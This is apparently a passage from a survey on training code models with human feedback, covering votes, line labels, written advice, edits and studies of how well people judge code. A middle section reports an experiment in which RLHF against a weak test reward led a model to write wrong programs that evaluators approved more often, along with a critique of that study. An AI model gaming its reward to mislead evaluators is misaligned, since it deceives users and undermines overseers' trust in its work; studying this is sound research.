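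The most demanding assumption for code is that judges can see the quality they are judging. Program A shows what happens when they can't. Suppose 20% of judges try an input such as 6, 8, 1 and notice the fault, and 95% of those choose B. The remaining 80% believe that both programs work, and three quarters of them choose A because it is easier to read. A's share of the votes is then

$$0.8 \times 0.75 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.61$$

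The fitted gap is $\ln(0.61/0.39) \approx 0.45$ in favour of the faulty program. With these preferences, B scores higher only if more than about 36% of judges notice the bug. The 20% is invented, and later experiments measure how often real programmers miss faults.

Adding judges makes this worse. The majority picks A about 70% of the time with five judges, 87% with 25 and 99% with 101. Filtering out unusual votes can have the same effect. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues kept only the three most similar judgements of each pair and dropped pairs where even those three differed widely, which raised a standard measure of agreement from 0.49 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect. Wang, Zeng and colleagues filtered written feedback in a similar way after finding that outliers were usually mistaken. For a program like A, though, the outlier would often be the judge who had tried the awkward input.

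Reinforcement learning then magnifies the error. If the reference model writes A and B equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of A by $(0.61/0.39)^{10}$, or about 88. It writes A, the faulty program, 99% of the time, although B received 39% of the votes. DPO has the same optimum.

No loss function can fix this from the labels alone, because judges who overlook a bug in A can produce the same 61% as judges who know that A is correct and prefer it. To tell the two cases apart, developers need information beyond the votes, such as a test with an unsorted input or a correction from someone who found the bug.

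## Training experiments with human votes, line labels, preferences and written corrections

Votes alone cannot distinguish a hidden fault from a difference in taste, so some researchers also ask people to mark each faulty line, write advice, draw on a screenshot, or edit the output. Few published experiments have trained a model on such feedback and measured the change, and most of those were small. Most used models with fewer than ten billion parameters and collected feedback only once.

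### Votes on Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow is a question-and-answer site for programmers. Readers vote answers up or down, and the asker can mark one answer as accepted. Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for question answering in programming domain using public community scoring*, turned these votes into rewards for GPT Neo, an open language model with 125 million parameters. They used Python questions about how to call particular libraries and interfaces, with 6,946 entries for training and 1,000 more recent ones for validation.

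A raw vote count partly measures how old and popular a question is, so the researchers tried two corrections. For a regression reward model, they divided each answer's votes by the number of answers to its question, cut off extreme values and rescaled the result. This only partly solves the problem, because the best answer to a popular question still scores higher than an equally good answer to an obscure one.

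To train a Bradley-Terry reward model, they compared answers to the same question, so the question's popularity no longer mattered. An answer with $v$ votes scored $\log_2(1+v)$, rounded to a whole number, plus one if the asker had accepted it. For example, an accepted answer with 7 votes tied with an unaccepted answer with 15. Answers with negative vote totals scored −1. They then paired each answer with the top answer to its question.

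Many questions had only one answer, so there was nothing to compare it with. Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk had their fine-tuned model write 6,872 more answers and assumed that all of them were bad. They gave these answers random scores centred on −0.5 in the regression data and marked them as the worse answer in each pair in the comparison data. The comparison data had only 1,804 rows before this, so most of the final comparisons probably came from this assumption and not from votes. The two reward models reached 93% and 95% accuracy on validation data, but a model could achieve much of that accuracy by learning to recognise machine-written text.

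PPO was stable with the regression reward. With the Bradley-Terry reward, the policy started repeating words and writing incoherent sentences, and the researchers abandoned the run. They do not give a cause, but one possibility is the difference in reward scale. The Bradley-Terry scores varied about ten times as widely as the regression scores, so the same starting KL penalty would have restrained the policy much less.

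Reinforcement learning raised the average regression reward from 0.126 to 0.187 but barely changed standard text metrics. Rouge-1, which counts words shared with a human answer, fell from 0.190 to 0.188, and BertScore, which compares meaning using a language model's internal representations, rose from 0.948 to 0.949. These metrics penalise correct answers that take a different approach from the human one. The reward model scores answers without a human reference, so its scores can differ from the metrics even when both work as intended.

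To compare the measures, the two researchers read ten generated answers to each of 100 questions and marked each answer useful or not. They scored each measure by the reciprocal of the rank it gave the highest-ranked useful answer (1 for first place, ½ for second). On answers from the final policy, the regression reward averaged 0.43, Rouge-1 0.41 and BertScore 0.33. On answers from the supervised model, Rouge-1 scored highest at 0.45, and the regression reward averaged 0.39. The two reward models barely agreed although both were based on the same votes, so the method of converting votes to scores evidently mattered as much as the votes themselves.

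The study's main weakness as evidence about code generation is that Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk removed every post containing a code block because they knew of no established way to grade generated code. As a result, their policy learned to write prose about programming.

### Line labels from several annotators

A vote on a whole answer does not show where the error is. In *Aligning Crowd-sourced Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning on Code Generation*, Wong and Tan (2025) asked annotators to mark each line of a program as correct or wrong, then combined the marks according to each annotator's reliability.

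Let $p_i$ be the probability that annotator $i$ labels a line correctly. Before anyone looks at a line, the method gives it even odds of being correct. Bayes' theorem then multiplies those odds by one factor per annotator:

$$\frac{P(\text{line correct})}{P(\text{line wrong})} = \prod_i \left(\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{\epsilon_i}$$

Here $\epsilon_i$ is $+1$ if the annotator marked the line correct and $-1$ if the annotator marked it wrong. Suppose three people with reliabilities 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3 look at the faulty last line of program A, `return list(set(shared))`:

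| Reliability | Label | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | wrong | 1/4 |
| 0.7 | correct | 7/3 |
| 0.3 | correct | 3/7 |

The product is 1/4, so the line has a 20% chance of being correct, although two of the three annotators approved it. The annotator with reliability 0.3 is wrong more often than right, so her approval counts as evidence against the line and cancels the approval from the annotator with reliability 0.7. If all three had approved the line, its chance of being correct would be 80%. If only the least reliable annotator had objected, the chance would be about 96%. An annotator with a reliability of 0.5 has no influence on the result.

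The weights depend on accurate estimates of reliability. Wong and Tan estimated reliability from 19 opening questions whose answers they already knew. In their illustration, a mistake lowers a reliability of 0.8 to 0.7, and a correct label raises one of 0.3 to 0.4. Their printed update formula, however, uses the log-odds of the known answer, which are infinite when the answer is certain, so a working version needs some cap.

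The model also gives each annotator a single reliability for good and bad lines alike. Suppose nine lines in ten are correct and one annotator approves everything. She is right 90% of the time, so each of her approvals multiplies the odds that a line is correct by nine, even though she approves every buggy line too. Like the Bradley-Terry loss, the formula assumes independent errors, so if ten people all skimmed past the same fault, the calculated probability that the line is correct would be close to 1.

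A line counts as correct when its probability exceeds one half, and the program's reward is the share of its lines that count as correct. PPO uses this number directly, with no reward model in between. Five of program A's six lines count as correct, so its reward is 0.83, even though the function returns the wrong answer. Adding six harmless lines would raise the reward to 0.92. A policy could therefore raise its reward by padding its programs, at least with longer training than in this experiment.

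Ten students labelled programs for 15 exercises from LeetCode, a programming practice site, separately for each of 17 code models with 160 million to 15 billion parameters. Each model had at most ten labelled programs per exercise to learn from, or 150 in total. Wong and Tan compared each model before and after training. On HumanEval, pass@1 rose for eight models, fell for three and stayed the same for six. The average gain was about 0.2 percentage points, or a third of one problem. Over half of the total gain came from InCoder 6B, which rose from 7.0% to 8.6%. On MBPP, nine of the 17 improved, again by about 0.2 points on average.

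Gains this small could easily come from chance. On HumanEval, for example, StarCoder2 3B's pass@1 fell from 20.2% to 19.4%, while its chance of at least one success in 100 attempts rose from 43.3% to 50.0%. The comparison also doesn't show whether the Bayesian weighting caused the gains, because it includes no model trained on a plain majority vote or on test results. Wong and Tan name the small amount of feedback as a significant limitation.

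### Written advice that a model applies

An annotator who finds a fault can often explain it in a sentence. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, extended to code the earlier method of fine-tuning on revisions guided by written advice, with tests in place of the scoring function. They call this imitation learning from language feedback, and it works as follows:

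1. The policy writes several programs for each task, and tests identify the programs that fail.
2. A person reads one failing program and writes what is wrong with it and how to fix it.
3. A second model, the refiner, receives the task, the program and the advice, and writes new versions.
4. Tests check the new versions, and the researchers keep those that pass.
5. The policy trains on the passing versions by supervised fine-tuning, with only the task description as the prompt.

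Because of the last step, the finished policy can be used without advice. In one example, the task was to add the three smallest positive numbers in a list, but the model's program added the three smallest numbers of any sign. The written advice was to ignore zero and negative numbers, and adding one line fixed the program.

The method has an interpretation in terms of KL divergence. Let $R(x,y)$ be 1 if program $y$ passes the tests for task $x$ and 0 if it fails, and define an ideal distribution $p^*(y \mid x) \propto e^{\beta R(x,y)}$. In this formula a larger $\beta$ gives the reward more influence, whereas in the usual RLHF penalty it gives the reward less. The goal is a policy close to the ideal:

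$$\mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \sum_y p^*(y \mid x) \log p^*(y \mid x) \;-\; \sum_y p^*(y \mid x) \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Training cannot change the first sum, which does not involve the policy. The second sum, with its minus sign, is the ordinary loss for supervised fine-tuning on programs drawn from $p^*$. Nobody can draw programs from $p^*$ directly, so Chen, Scheurer and colleagues draw them from another distribution, $q$, and correct for the difference with weights:

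$$-\sum_y q(y \mid x)\, \frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Steps 1 to 4 define $q$. The closer $q$ is to the ideal, the fewer samples the estimate needs. In the experiment, the researchers trained on one randomly chosen passing program per task and did not calculate these weights, so the derivation motivates the procedure but does not guarantee its result.

In this derivation, tests alone define a good program, and people's advice only helps the refiner find one. A person's view that a program is hard to read does not affect $R$. Annotators see only programs that fail the tests, so they would never see Program A if the tests missed its fault.

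The experiment used CodeGen-Mono 6.1B, an open code model, as both policy and refiner. The model made 30 attempts at each of MBPP's 974 tasks and produced no passing program for 321 of them. Paid annotators chose one failing program per task that looked easy to fix, wrote advice on fixing it, and corrected it themselves with as few changes as possible. After checks, 195 sets of program, advice and correction remained. Each set took 27 minutes on average and cost $23, for a total of about $4,500.

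Before training on this data, the researchers checked whether the model could use advice at all. Given relevant advice, it found at least one passing fix in ten attempts 13.8% of the time. When they shuffled the advice between tasks, the figure fell to 4.0%. They then trained the refiner on 44 of the human corrections and ran it on 128 other tasks. It produced a passing program for 61% of them, which gave 78 training examples for the policy. The table shows results on 100 separate tasks:

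| Training data for the policy | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 26% | 59% |
| MBPP's own reference solutions | 22% | 63% |
| Corrections written by people | 33% | 68% |
| Refinements guided by human advice | 36% | 68% |
| Advice and refinements from InstructGPT (best version) | 25% | 59% |

Training on the reference solutions lowered pass@1, even though the solutions are correct. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues suggest that these solutions are too unlike what the model would write. They measured each program's probability under the starting model and found more highly improbable programs among the reference solutions than among the corrections or refinements. A repaired version of the model's own attempt requires a smaller change to the model and targets an error that it makes.

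The refinements' lead over the human corrections is much less secure. It is three tasks in a hundred, and it disappears at pass@10. Choosing a different hundred tasks could shift a pass rate of 36% by about five points in either direction. The comparison also slightly favours the refinements because, although both policies trained on programs for the same tasks, the refiner had learned from 44 further corrections.

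InstructGPT's advice was worse than people's. In samples of 50, it addressed an average of 1.1 bugs, compared with 1.8 for human advice, and in 14% of cases the model wrote that nothing needed fixing. InstructGPT dates from 2022, and the researchers expected the gap to narrow as models improved. The refiner succeeded less often, though, when longer human advice covered several bugs.

The researchers did not compare human advice with spending the same money on more attempts from the model. For the $23 that each example cost, they could have generated many more attempts, kept any that passed and trained on those without human help. Their results show that advice works on tasks where 30 attempts fail, but not that it is the cheapest way to get a correct program. They also mention an earlier, less successful attempt at Anthropic, where researchers used written feedback to prompt new answers,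 had crowdworkers rank them, and trained a preference model on the rankings. This improved code generation no more than prompting did.

### Edits from developers at work

Developers already correct generated code in their editors, so their edits might supply similar data without hired annotators. For *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026) collected 53,614 before-and-after pairs from 1,141 users of an extension for the Visual Studio Code editor. They fine-tuned six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to predict a snippet's final state from the original suggestion and the developer's first edit.

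The models' predictions became more similar to what developers wrote. The average CodeBERTScore, which measures code similarity from 0 to 1, rose by 0.17 where developers had adjusted names and values and by 0.12 where they had changed what the code did. Larger general models, given only three examples in the prompt, still captured the developers' intentions better, but they often changed too much or undid the developers' own edits. The files came without tests, so it is unknown whether the predicted programs worked.

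These edits are less clearly corrections than the paid annotators' edits. In Liang and colleagues' data, 56% of edited versions changed what the code does, for example by adding a method. Such a change may mean that the suggestion was wrong, or only that the developer had moved on to the next feature. Developers may also leave a correction unfinished. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* argues that a partly improved version is a poor target for imitation but forms a sound preference pair with the original, because it is still the better of the two. Only one program in such a pair comes from the model, whereas ordinary RLHF pairs usually contain two of the model's own outputs.

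### Rankings against direct edits

*Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* (Wu, Swearngin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at Apple that compared rankings with richer feedback on one task, writing web pages from short descriptions. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, an open code model, wrote the pages. Twenty-one professional designers judged screenshots of them in four ways, spending ten and a half minutes on each. They chose the better of two pages, wrote comments on one page, drew boxes or points on a page with a note attached, or revised the page in a design program.

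Every type of feedback became preference pairs. For comments and sketches, a language model edited the page's code to follow the designer's notes, and the new page was treated as better than the old one. Each note attached to a sketch came with the code for the part of the page the designer had marked. For revisions, the designer's version was the preferred page.

To estimate the quality of the pairs, six members of the research team chose the better page in a sample without knowing the designer's choice or the type of feedback. The researchers then trained a separate reward model on each type, used it to choose training examples for the policy, and compared the resulting policies:

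| Feedback | Annotations collected | Researchers agreed with the label | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 1,063 | 49.2% | Worst of all six tested |
| Comments | 152 | 57.3% | No improvement |
| Sketches with notes | 181 | 63.6% | Best |
| Revisions | 64 | 76.1% | Better than the starting model |

Designers spent the same time on each method, so the comparison helps show which feedback to collect when an expert has only ten minutes. They produced rankings about 16 times as fast as revisions, but training on rankings still gave the worst policy. Agreement on the rankings was close to chance, so extra pairs added little that a reward model could learn. According to Wu and colleagues, sketches did better than revisions because there were almost three times as many of them.

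Agreement is an imperfect measure of label quality here because the team had already discarded the worst pages, keeping the top 8 of every 32. Designers therefore often had to rank two pages of similar quality. Revision pairs are easier to judge because each contains a page and an attempt to improve it. Rankings of more varied pages might have shown higher agreement. Wu and colleagues see a more fundamental limit in rankings, which is that designers can only choose among pages the model already writes, while in a revision they can introduce something it would rarely produce.

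The reward model started from UIClip, an existing model that scores screenshots, and was trained on both designers' pairs and pairs labelled by UIClip. It then scored about 400,000 newly generated pages. For each description, the highest-scoring page was paired with a random alternative, and the policies were trained on these pairs with ORPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. The 181 sketch annotations therefore influenced training on far more pages than any designer saw. Training with UIClip without designers' feedback also improved on the starting model, so part of the gain came from avoiding obvious flaws such as overlapping text.

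The same six researchers made the 405 judgements in the final comparison, about 27 for each pair of policies. They judged blind, but they shared a workplace and probably some tastes with the designers. In a further test, the sketch-trained reward model improved two more code models, with 3 and 30 billion parameters. The same researchers preferred the larger model's pages to those of GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time. All three improved models come from the Qwen family, and everyone judged pictures of pages, so they could not tell whether a button worked when clicked.

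The results agree with those of Chen, Scheurer and colleagues in one respect. In both experiments, advice that a model carried out did at least as well as corrections people made by hand. Apple's comments failed, though. They were typically broad, such as a complaint about a screen's information hierarchy. The sketch notes were about half as long and tied to a particular element, which probably made them easier for a model to carry out.

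### Explanations of repairs

In Apple's experiment, people supplied training labels and a few researchers judged the outcome. In *Beyond Correct Patches*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used developers' judgements only for evaluation. They trained models to fix bugs and explain them to programmers, using a variant of DPO that they call DPO-F+. Two hundred developers then compared the explanations, making 4,000 judgements in total.

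The training labels came from tests and GPT-4 rather than from people. The researchers started with 53 novices' C++ solutions to three exercises and expanded them to 534 scripts through changes such as renaming variables. Three language models wrote explanations and repaired programs. An answer was labeled preferred if its program passed every test and GPT-4 gave its explanation an average of at least 4 out of 5 on seven criteria chosen by the researchers, including brevity and ease of understanding. All other answers were labeled rejected. This produced 6,284 pairs. People reviewed 100 of GPT-4's assessments, with 95% agreement between reviewers.

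DPO-F+ adds a reward model's opinion to the DPO loss. Write $\Delta_\pi$ and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ for the log probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected answer under the policy and the reference model, and $\Delta_r$ for the gap between their reward scores. Leaving out a separate KL penalty, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\Delta_\pi - \Delta_{\text{ref}} + \lambda \Delta_r\big)$$

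The printed formula gives near-ties more weight than clear wins, although Fang and colleagues say it does the opposite. At the start of training $\Delta_\pi$ equals $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$, so a near-tie has an update weight of 0.5, while a pair with $\lambda\Delta_r = 2$ has a weight of 0.12. Subtracting the reward gap, as a margin loss does, would produce the effect they describe. Either their code differs from the formula or the method works for some other reason.

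On novices' programs, CodeLlama-7B-Instruct's pass@1 rose from 8.4% to 10.9% with standard DPO and to 14.2% with DPO-F+. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real issues from software projects, the starting model resolved 6 issues, the DPO version 15 and the DPO-F+ version 20. For this test, the researchers trained on other SWE-bench issues and used a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to help locate the relevant files.

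In the human study, 200 developers each saw 20 buggy programs with an explanation from each version and chose a favourite. The study covered 200 programs, with about 20 judgements for each. Developers chose DPO-F+ 54.3% of the time, standard DPO 23.1% and the starting model 22.6%. The researchers report an extremely strong statistical result, but it treats all 4,000 choices as independent even though each developer made 20 of them. Their count by developer is safer, and it shows DPO-F+ as the favourite of 120 of the 200. That would happen less than 1% of the time if each developer had an even chance of favouring it.

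The study is good evidence that people like explanations trained on these criteria, but it does not measure whether they understood the bug better or could fix the next one alone. The novice tests used the same three exercises as the training data, with different submissions. The study's main finding about human feedback is that developers preferred the trained explanations even though the training labels came from tests and an LLM judge and took no developer time.

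### How far one small round can go

The experiments are better at detecting large effects than at ranking similar methods. Reliably distinguishing pass rates of 36% and 33% on two separate sets of tasks would require about 3,900 tasks in each set. Testing both policies on the same tasks, as Chen, Scheurer and colleagues did, reduces that number, but probably not to 100. Their ten-point gain over the starting model is therefore more believable than their three-point lead over human corrections. Wong and Tan's average gain of 0.2 points is too small to support a conclusion about line labels.

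Feedback from one round describes the mistakes of the model that people judged. Training removes some of those mistakes and can introduce others that no annotator has seen. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues designed their method for repeated use but tested only one round, so further rounds might increase their gain, add nothing or reverse it. Apple's reward model improved two newer or smaller related models without new annotations, which is limited evidence that feedback can stay useful beyond the model it was collected on.

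Differences between tasks also make it hard to say which type of feedback is best in general. Rankings worked badly for visual design when the pages were of similar quality, and even experts disagreed about them. When two programs differ in correctness, a ranking by someone who runs both could be a reliable label. Whether programmers notice such differences when they judge code would have to be tested separately.

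## Experiments on how well people judge code

A labeller may choose the worse of two programs because she missed a fault or was swayed by tidy presentation. She may also want something different from what the researchers had in mind, in which case her label isn't a mistake. These causes call for different remedies. More time might help a labeller find a bug, but it won't change a beginner's preference for code he can follow.

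### Accuracy on pairs with a known answer

If researchers already know which of two programs is better, they can count the faults that human judges miss. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, built 1,219 such pairs of Python programs. In 660 pairs, one program fails tests that the other passes. In 352, both programs work but one needs fewer processor instructions. In the other 207, a security scanner finds a vulnerability in only one program. Three developers from a team of 18 judged each pair, and the majority decided. Nearly all of the team had more than two years' programming experience.

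The study's accuracy score counts a tie as half right. Separating the ties from the actual choices gives a clearer picture:

| Property | Accuracy score | Chose the better program | Tie | Chose the worse program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 84.9% | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% |
| Efficiency | 74.9% | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% |
| Security | 59.7% | 22.8% | 73.9% | 3.3% |

Security has the lowest score, but the developers usually saw no difference between the two programs and seldom picked the vulnerable one. A reward model trained on such labels would learn little about security, whereas the efficiency labels would train it to prefer the less efficient program in one pair out of five. Discarding low-confidence labels would not have helped, because the developers never reported low confidence. They reported very high confidence more often for security (19.2%) than for efficiency (11.3%).

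The correctness score may overstate how well the developers can judge correctness. A person always wrote the correct program and a model always wrote the wrong one, so the developers could have told them apart by style. The researchers also kept only clear-cut pairs, while two samples from the same policy are often closer in quality.

Each developer spent 7.8 minutes on a pair, so a majority label from three developers took 23.4 minutes of work. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues estimated the cost at $6.10, assuming California's minimum wage, which is probably less than experienced programmers would accept. At that rate, labelling one pair for each of InstructGPT's 33,000 ranking prompts would take almost 13,000 hours and cost about $200,000.

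Language models were much cheaper judges than the developers, but the best one in the study scored only 68.9% on correctness. The best model scores were 81.2% on efficiency and 99.5% on security, both higher than the developers' scores. The models date from 2024, so the comparison with people is out of date, but the human results are still useful.

### Programs trained against an easy check

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when a policy adapts to its judges, using question answering and programming tasks. For programming, they used algorithmic problems from APPS, which have an average of 34 unit tests each, and counted a program as correct only if it passed every test. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder 7B, an open code model, on about 2,100 reference solutions, then trained it with PPO on a similar number of problems.

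The researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so despite the paper's title, they based the reward on how evaluators tested programs. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. A program therefore earned the reward if it passed the two easiest APPS tests for its problem, meaning the two that the most programs from the starting model passed. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, compared with 0.63 between one evaluator and another and 0.49 for the full test suite.

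Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, then evaluated programs for 250 problems without knowing whether each program came from the starting model or the trained one. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on inputs of their choice. A program counted as approved if the evaluator was more than 50% confident that it was correct.

Training raised approval by 14.3 percentage points but hardly changed correctness. The evaluators' error rate rose by about the same amount, from 31.3% to 45.7%, which implies that almost all the extra approvals went to wrong programs if correctness stayed level. On problems that both models got wrong, the false positive rate (the share of wrong programs that evaluators approved) was 29.6% for the starting model and 47.9% for the trained model.

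The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. Nine of the ten made more errors on those programs, but with so few evaluators the increase was only just statistically significant ($p = 0.049$).

These rates can replace the invented figure in the earlier calculation for programs A and B, which assumed that 20% of judges notice A's fault. If everyone who withheld approval in this experiment had noticed a fault, the share who noticed would be about 70% before training and 52% after. With those shares, the same formula gives the correct program, B, a lead of 1.06 before training and 0.47 after, so B still wins, but by less than half as much. Labellers who skim would notice fewer faults than people who have ten minutes and can run the code.

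### How the wrong programs escaped notice

Wen and colleagues read the programs alongside the evaluators' explanations. They found that wrong programs from the starting model typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while those from the trained model could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests.

The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. On one problem, the starting model's program passed 58.3% of the APPS tests and the trained model's passed 26.8%. Evaluators still recognized more easily that the starting model's program was wrong, because its mistake was in a short function called `check`. The trained model's program used nested loops and conditions, so the evaluators relied on their own tests, all of which the program passed.

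Evaluators also looked for code that might fail in unusual cases, such as a line reading a list position that may not exist. In a problem about giving change at a cinema, an evaluator caught such a line in the starting model's program. The trained model's program had no such line and passed five of the evaluator's tests, but was still wrong.

The model need not have learned anything about people to produce these results, because the reward was higher for programs that work on simple inputs, and evaluators mostly tried simple inputs. The loss of readability is harder to explain because the reward did not depend on readability, although this also means that nothing discouraged tangled code. A reward model trained on real preferences might have penalised tangled code, since labellers can see it, or might have encouraged reassuring comments. The experiment could therefore overstate or understate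 the effect of ordinary RLHF.

A control run suggests that the weak reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused these problems. The researchers trained the same starting model with a reward for passing every APPS test and had people judge its programs on 160 of the problems. Correctness rose this time, and approval and the false positive rate rose much less than under the two-test reward. Evaluators became more confident, and their confidence matched the programs' correctness more closely.

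The finding about confidence needs some caution because the evaluators' pay favored claiming certainty. A correct verdict given with full confidence earned $9 and an incorrect one earned $1, while answering "unsure" earned $2. An evaluator who guessed at random but claimed full confidence would therefore earn $5 on average. Wen and colleagues chose this scheme to discourage unsure answers, and they warn against reading the confidence levels as probabilities.

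### Doubts about the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original paper's code. They suggest that much of its evidence may be due to major bugs that made the training set-up unrealistic and prone to reward hacking. They reviewed the programming setting and both question-answering settings, but re-ran only one. After correcting the problems, they found no support for the original claim in that setting.

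One failed re-run cannot overturn the results in all three settings. The control run also gives some evidence that the programming set-up could train a model properly when the reward was sound. However, it does not make the two-test reward realistic, and the 18-point rise in false positives needs independent replication before anyone treats it as typical. In the LessWrong version of their critique, the critics add that they do not question the general claim that training on human feedback creates incentives to mislead people. One study outside programming that supports this claim is *Machine Bullshit* (2025), in which RLHF raised satisfaction ratings and also made empty rhetoric and unverified claims more common.

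Even if the programming result holds, it may not apply more widely, because it comes from a small model, short puzzles and ten students. More skilled evaluators might catch more errors, but stronger models might make errors that are harder to catch. In everyday work, people may look at code less closely than paid evaluators do. *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (2025) cites a study by Al Madi in which programmers using GitHub Copilot gave less visual attention to AI-generated code.

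### What programmers like and what helps them

People can also prefer a worse assistant without misjudging whether its code is correct. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared programmers' preferences with their performance. Its 243 participants, four fifths of them students, solved programming tasks for 35 minutes. Some had no assistant, and the rest used one of seven models through either automatic suggestions or a chat window. The models did not see the task descriptions, so they had to infer what the programmer wanted, as they would in ordinary work.

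Participants without an assistant spent an average of 400 seconds per task. The table compares the three models that the researchers tested in both forms:

| Model | Change in time per task | Suggestions accepted | Chat messages with code copied | Helpfulness out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |
| CodeLlama 34B | −64 seconds | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| CodeLlama 7B | +10 seconds | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |

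CodeLlama 34B was the least popular of the three models, although people who used it worked faster than those who used the smaller CodeLlama (22.8% faster in the chat version). Preference labels from this study would therefore have favoured the smaller, less useful CodeLlama.

The participants' comments suggest why, since more than half of those about CodeLlama 34B's automatic suggestions were complaints that the model lacked context. Its suggestions were often irrelevant to the existing code or in the wrong programming language. The chat version took about ten seconds to reply, twice as long as the others. Mozannar and colleagues found no significant effect of this delay on performance, but the delay would still count against an answer labeled by whether its code was copied.

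The paper's conclusion that preferences do not correlate with performance is too broad for these data. GPT-3.5 came first on both measures in the table, so the evidence for the conclusion is the reversed order of the two CodeLlama models. The difference between their acceptance rates could be due to chance ($p = 0.19$), and each condition had only about 25 to 35 participants. None of the assistants significantly changed how many tasks people completed. The study does show that a preference can reflect speed or relevance as well as the quality of the code. How often accepted suggestions stayed in the code over the next minute matched performance better, with CodeLlama 34B ahead of CodeLlama 7B.

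There is less direct evidence that presentation alone sways people who judge code. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues removed comments from the programs with known answers, fearing that comments might make faulty code sound right. When they put the comments back, their automated judges chose the correct program less often. They did not run the same comparison with people.

### When people want different programs

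Some disagreements about code have no correct answer. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues also asked developers which of two programs they would use, without naming a property to judge. The researchers started with 309 tasks, generated eight solutions to each and picked the two that differed most. They then removed the pairs on which the three developers gave conflicting preferences or saw a tie, which left 145. In some of these, the two programs had different strengths, so the opposite choice would also have been reasonable.

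Dropping contested pairs makes a dataset look cleaner but hides differences between users. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) studied novice software engineering students during a semester of coursework. The students judged whether an AI system's output was correct and whether it suited the task, and they changed or rejected output that did not meet their needs. InstructGPT's labellers had to guess whether an output suited the user's task.

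A narrower question can reduce this disagreement. If developers ask labellers which program is faster, the answers do not depend on how much each labeller values speed, though they can still be wrong. Someone still has to decide how much speed matters relative to readability, and collecting more votes on each property will not settle that.

### More time and better tests

Extra time should help people catch more bugs, but none of these studies tested this by giving people different amounts of time for the same program. Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs even though they used almost all of their ten minutes. Contractors in an OpenAI study of code review took a median of about fifty minutes per program and still missed many bugs that language models caught.

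Running the code helps only when someone chooses an input that exposes the fault, such as 6, 8, 1 for program A. Software can generate more varied inputs, but each test also needs the correct output. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites earlier findings that generated tests most often fail because the expected value is wrong. The expected values in these tests also tend to match what a program does rather than what its author intended.

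With a preference pair, a developer could avoid part of this problem by running both programs on many inputs and showing the judge a case where the outputs differ. For A and B, the judge would see 8, 1, 6 beside 1, 6, 8 and would only have to decide which list is sorted. These studies did not test this approach, and it would fail whenever both programs made the same mistake.

Research outside programming supports showing people the consequences before asking for a rating. In *RLHS* (2025), people used an AI assistant in a simulated marketplace and rated it both immediately and after learning how their decisions turned out. Satisfaction with the ordinary RLHF model fell significantly once people knew the outcome. A model trained on simulated hindsight received slightly lower immediate ratings than the ordinary one, but significantly higher ratings after the outcome. Running a program gives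 similar hindsight, though some outcomes, such as how hard the program is to maintain, take months to appear.

### Critiques written by a model

A person who misses a bug may recognise it once somebody points it out. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested this with CriticGPT, a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. CriticGPT reads a request and a program and writes a critique made up of comments on particular passages of the code.

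To create training data for the critic, contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each bug as a code reviewer would. They were asked to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then compared several critiques of each program, rating them on overall quality and on whether they caught the inserted bug, missed other severe problems, or contained invented bugs or trivial complaints. The researchers used these ratings to train the critic with a reward model and PPO, as OpenAI had done for InstructGPT.

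After training, a search procedure generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest score. Each critique's score was its reward score plus a bonus for each passage it commented on. Raising the bonus produced longer critiques, which found more real bugs but also made more false claims.

Inserting bugs gave contractors a known bug to look for. They agreed much more often about whether a critique mentioned that bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained trivial complaints. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, but less often when they had a description of a known bug. Critics trained only on programs without inserted bugs did much worse in automated evaluations, probably because the labels were less consistent.

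The researchers then compared CriticGPT with contractors from the pool that labelled ChatGPT's training data. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and could run the code. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. In the 10% of cases where a separate bug detector was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' results mainly to shorter reviews, followed by unfamiliarity with particular libraries and the difficulty of the bugs.

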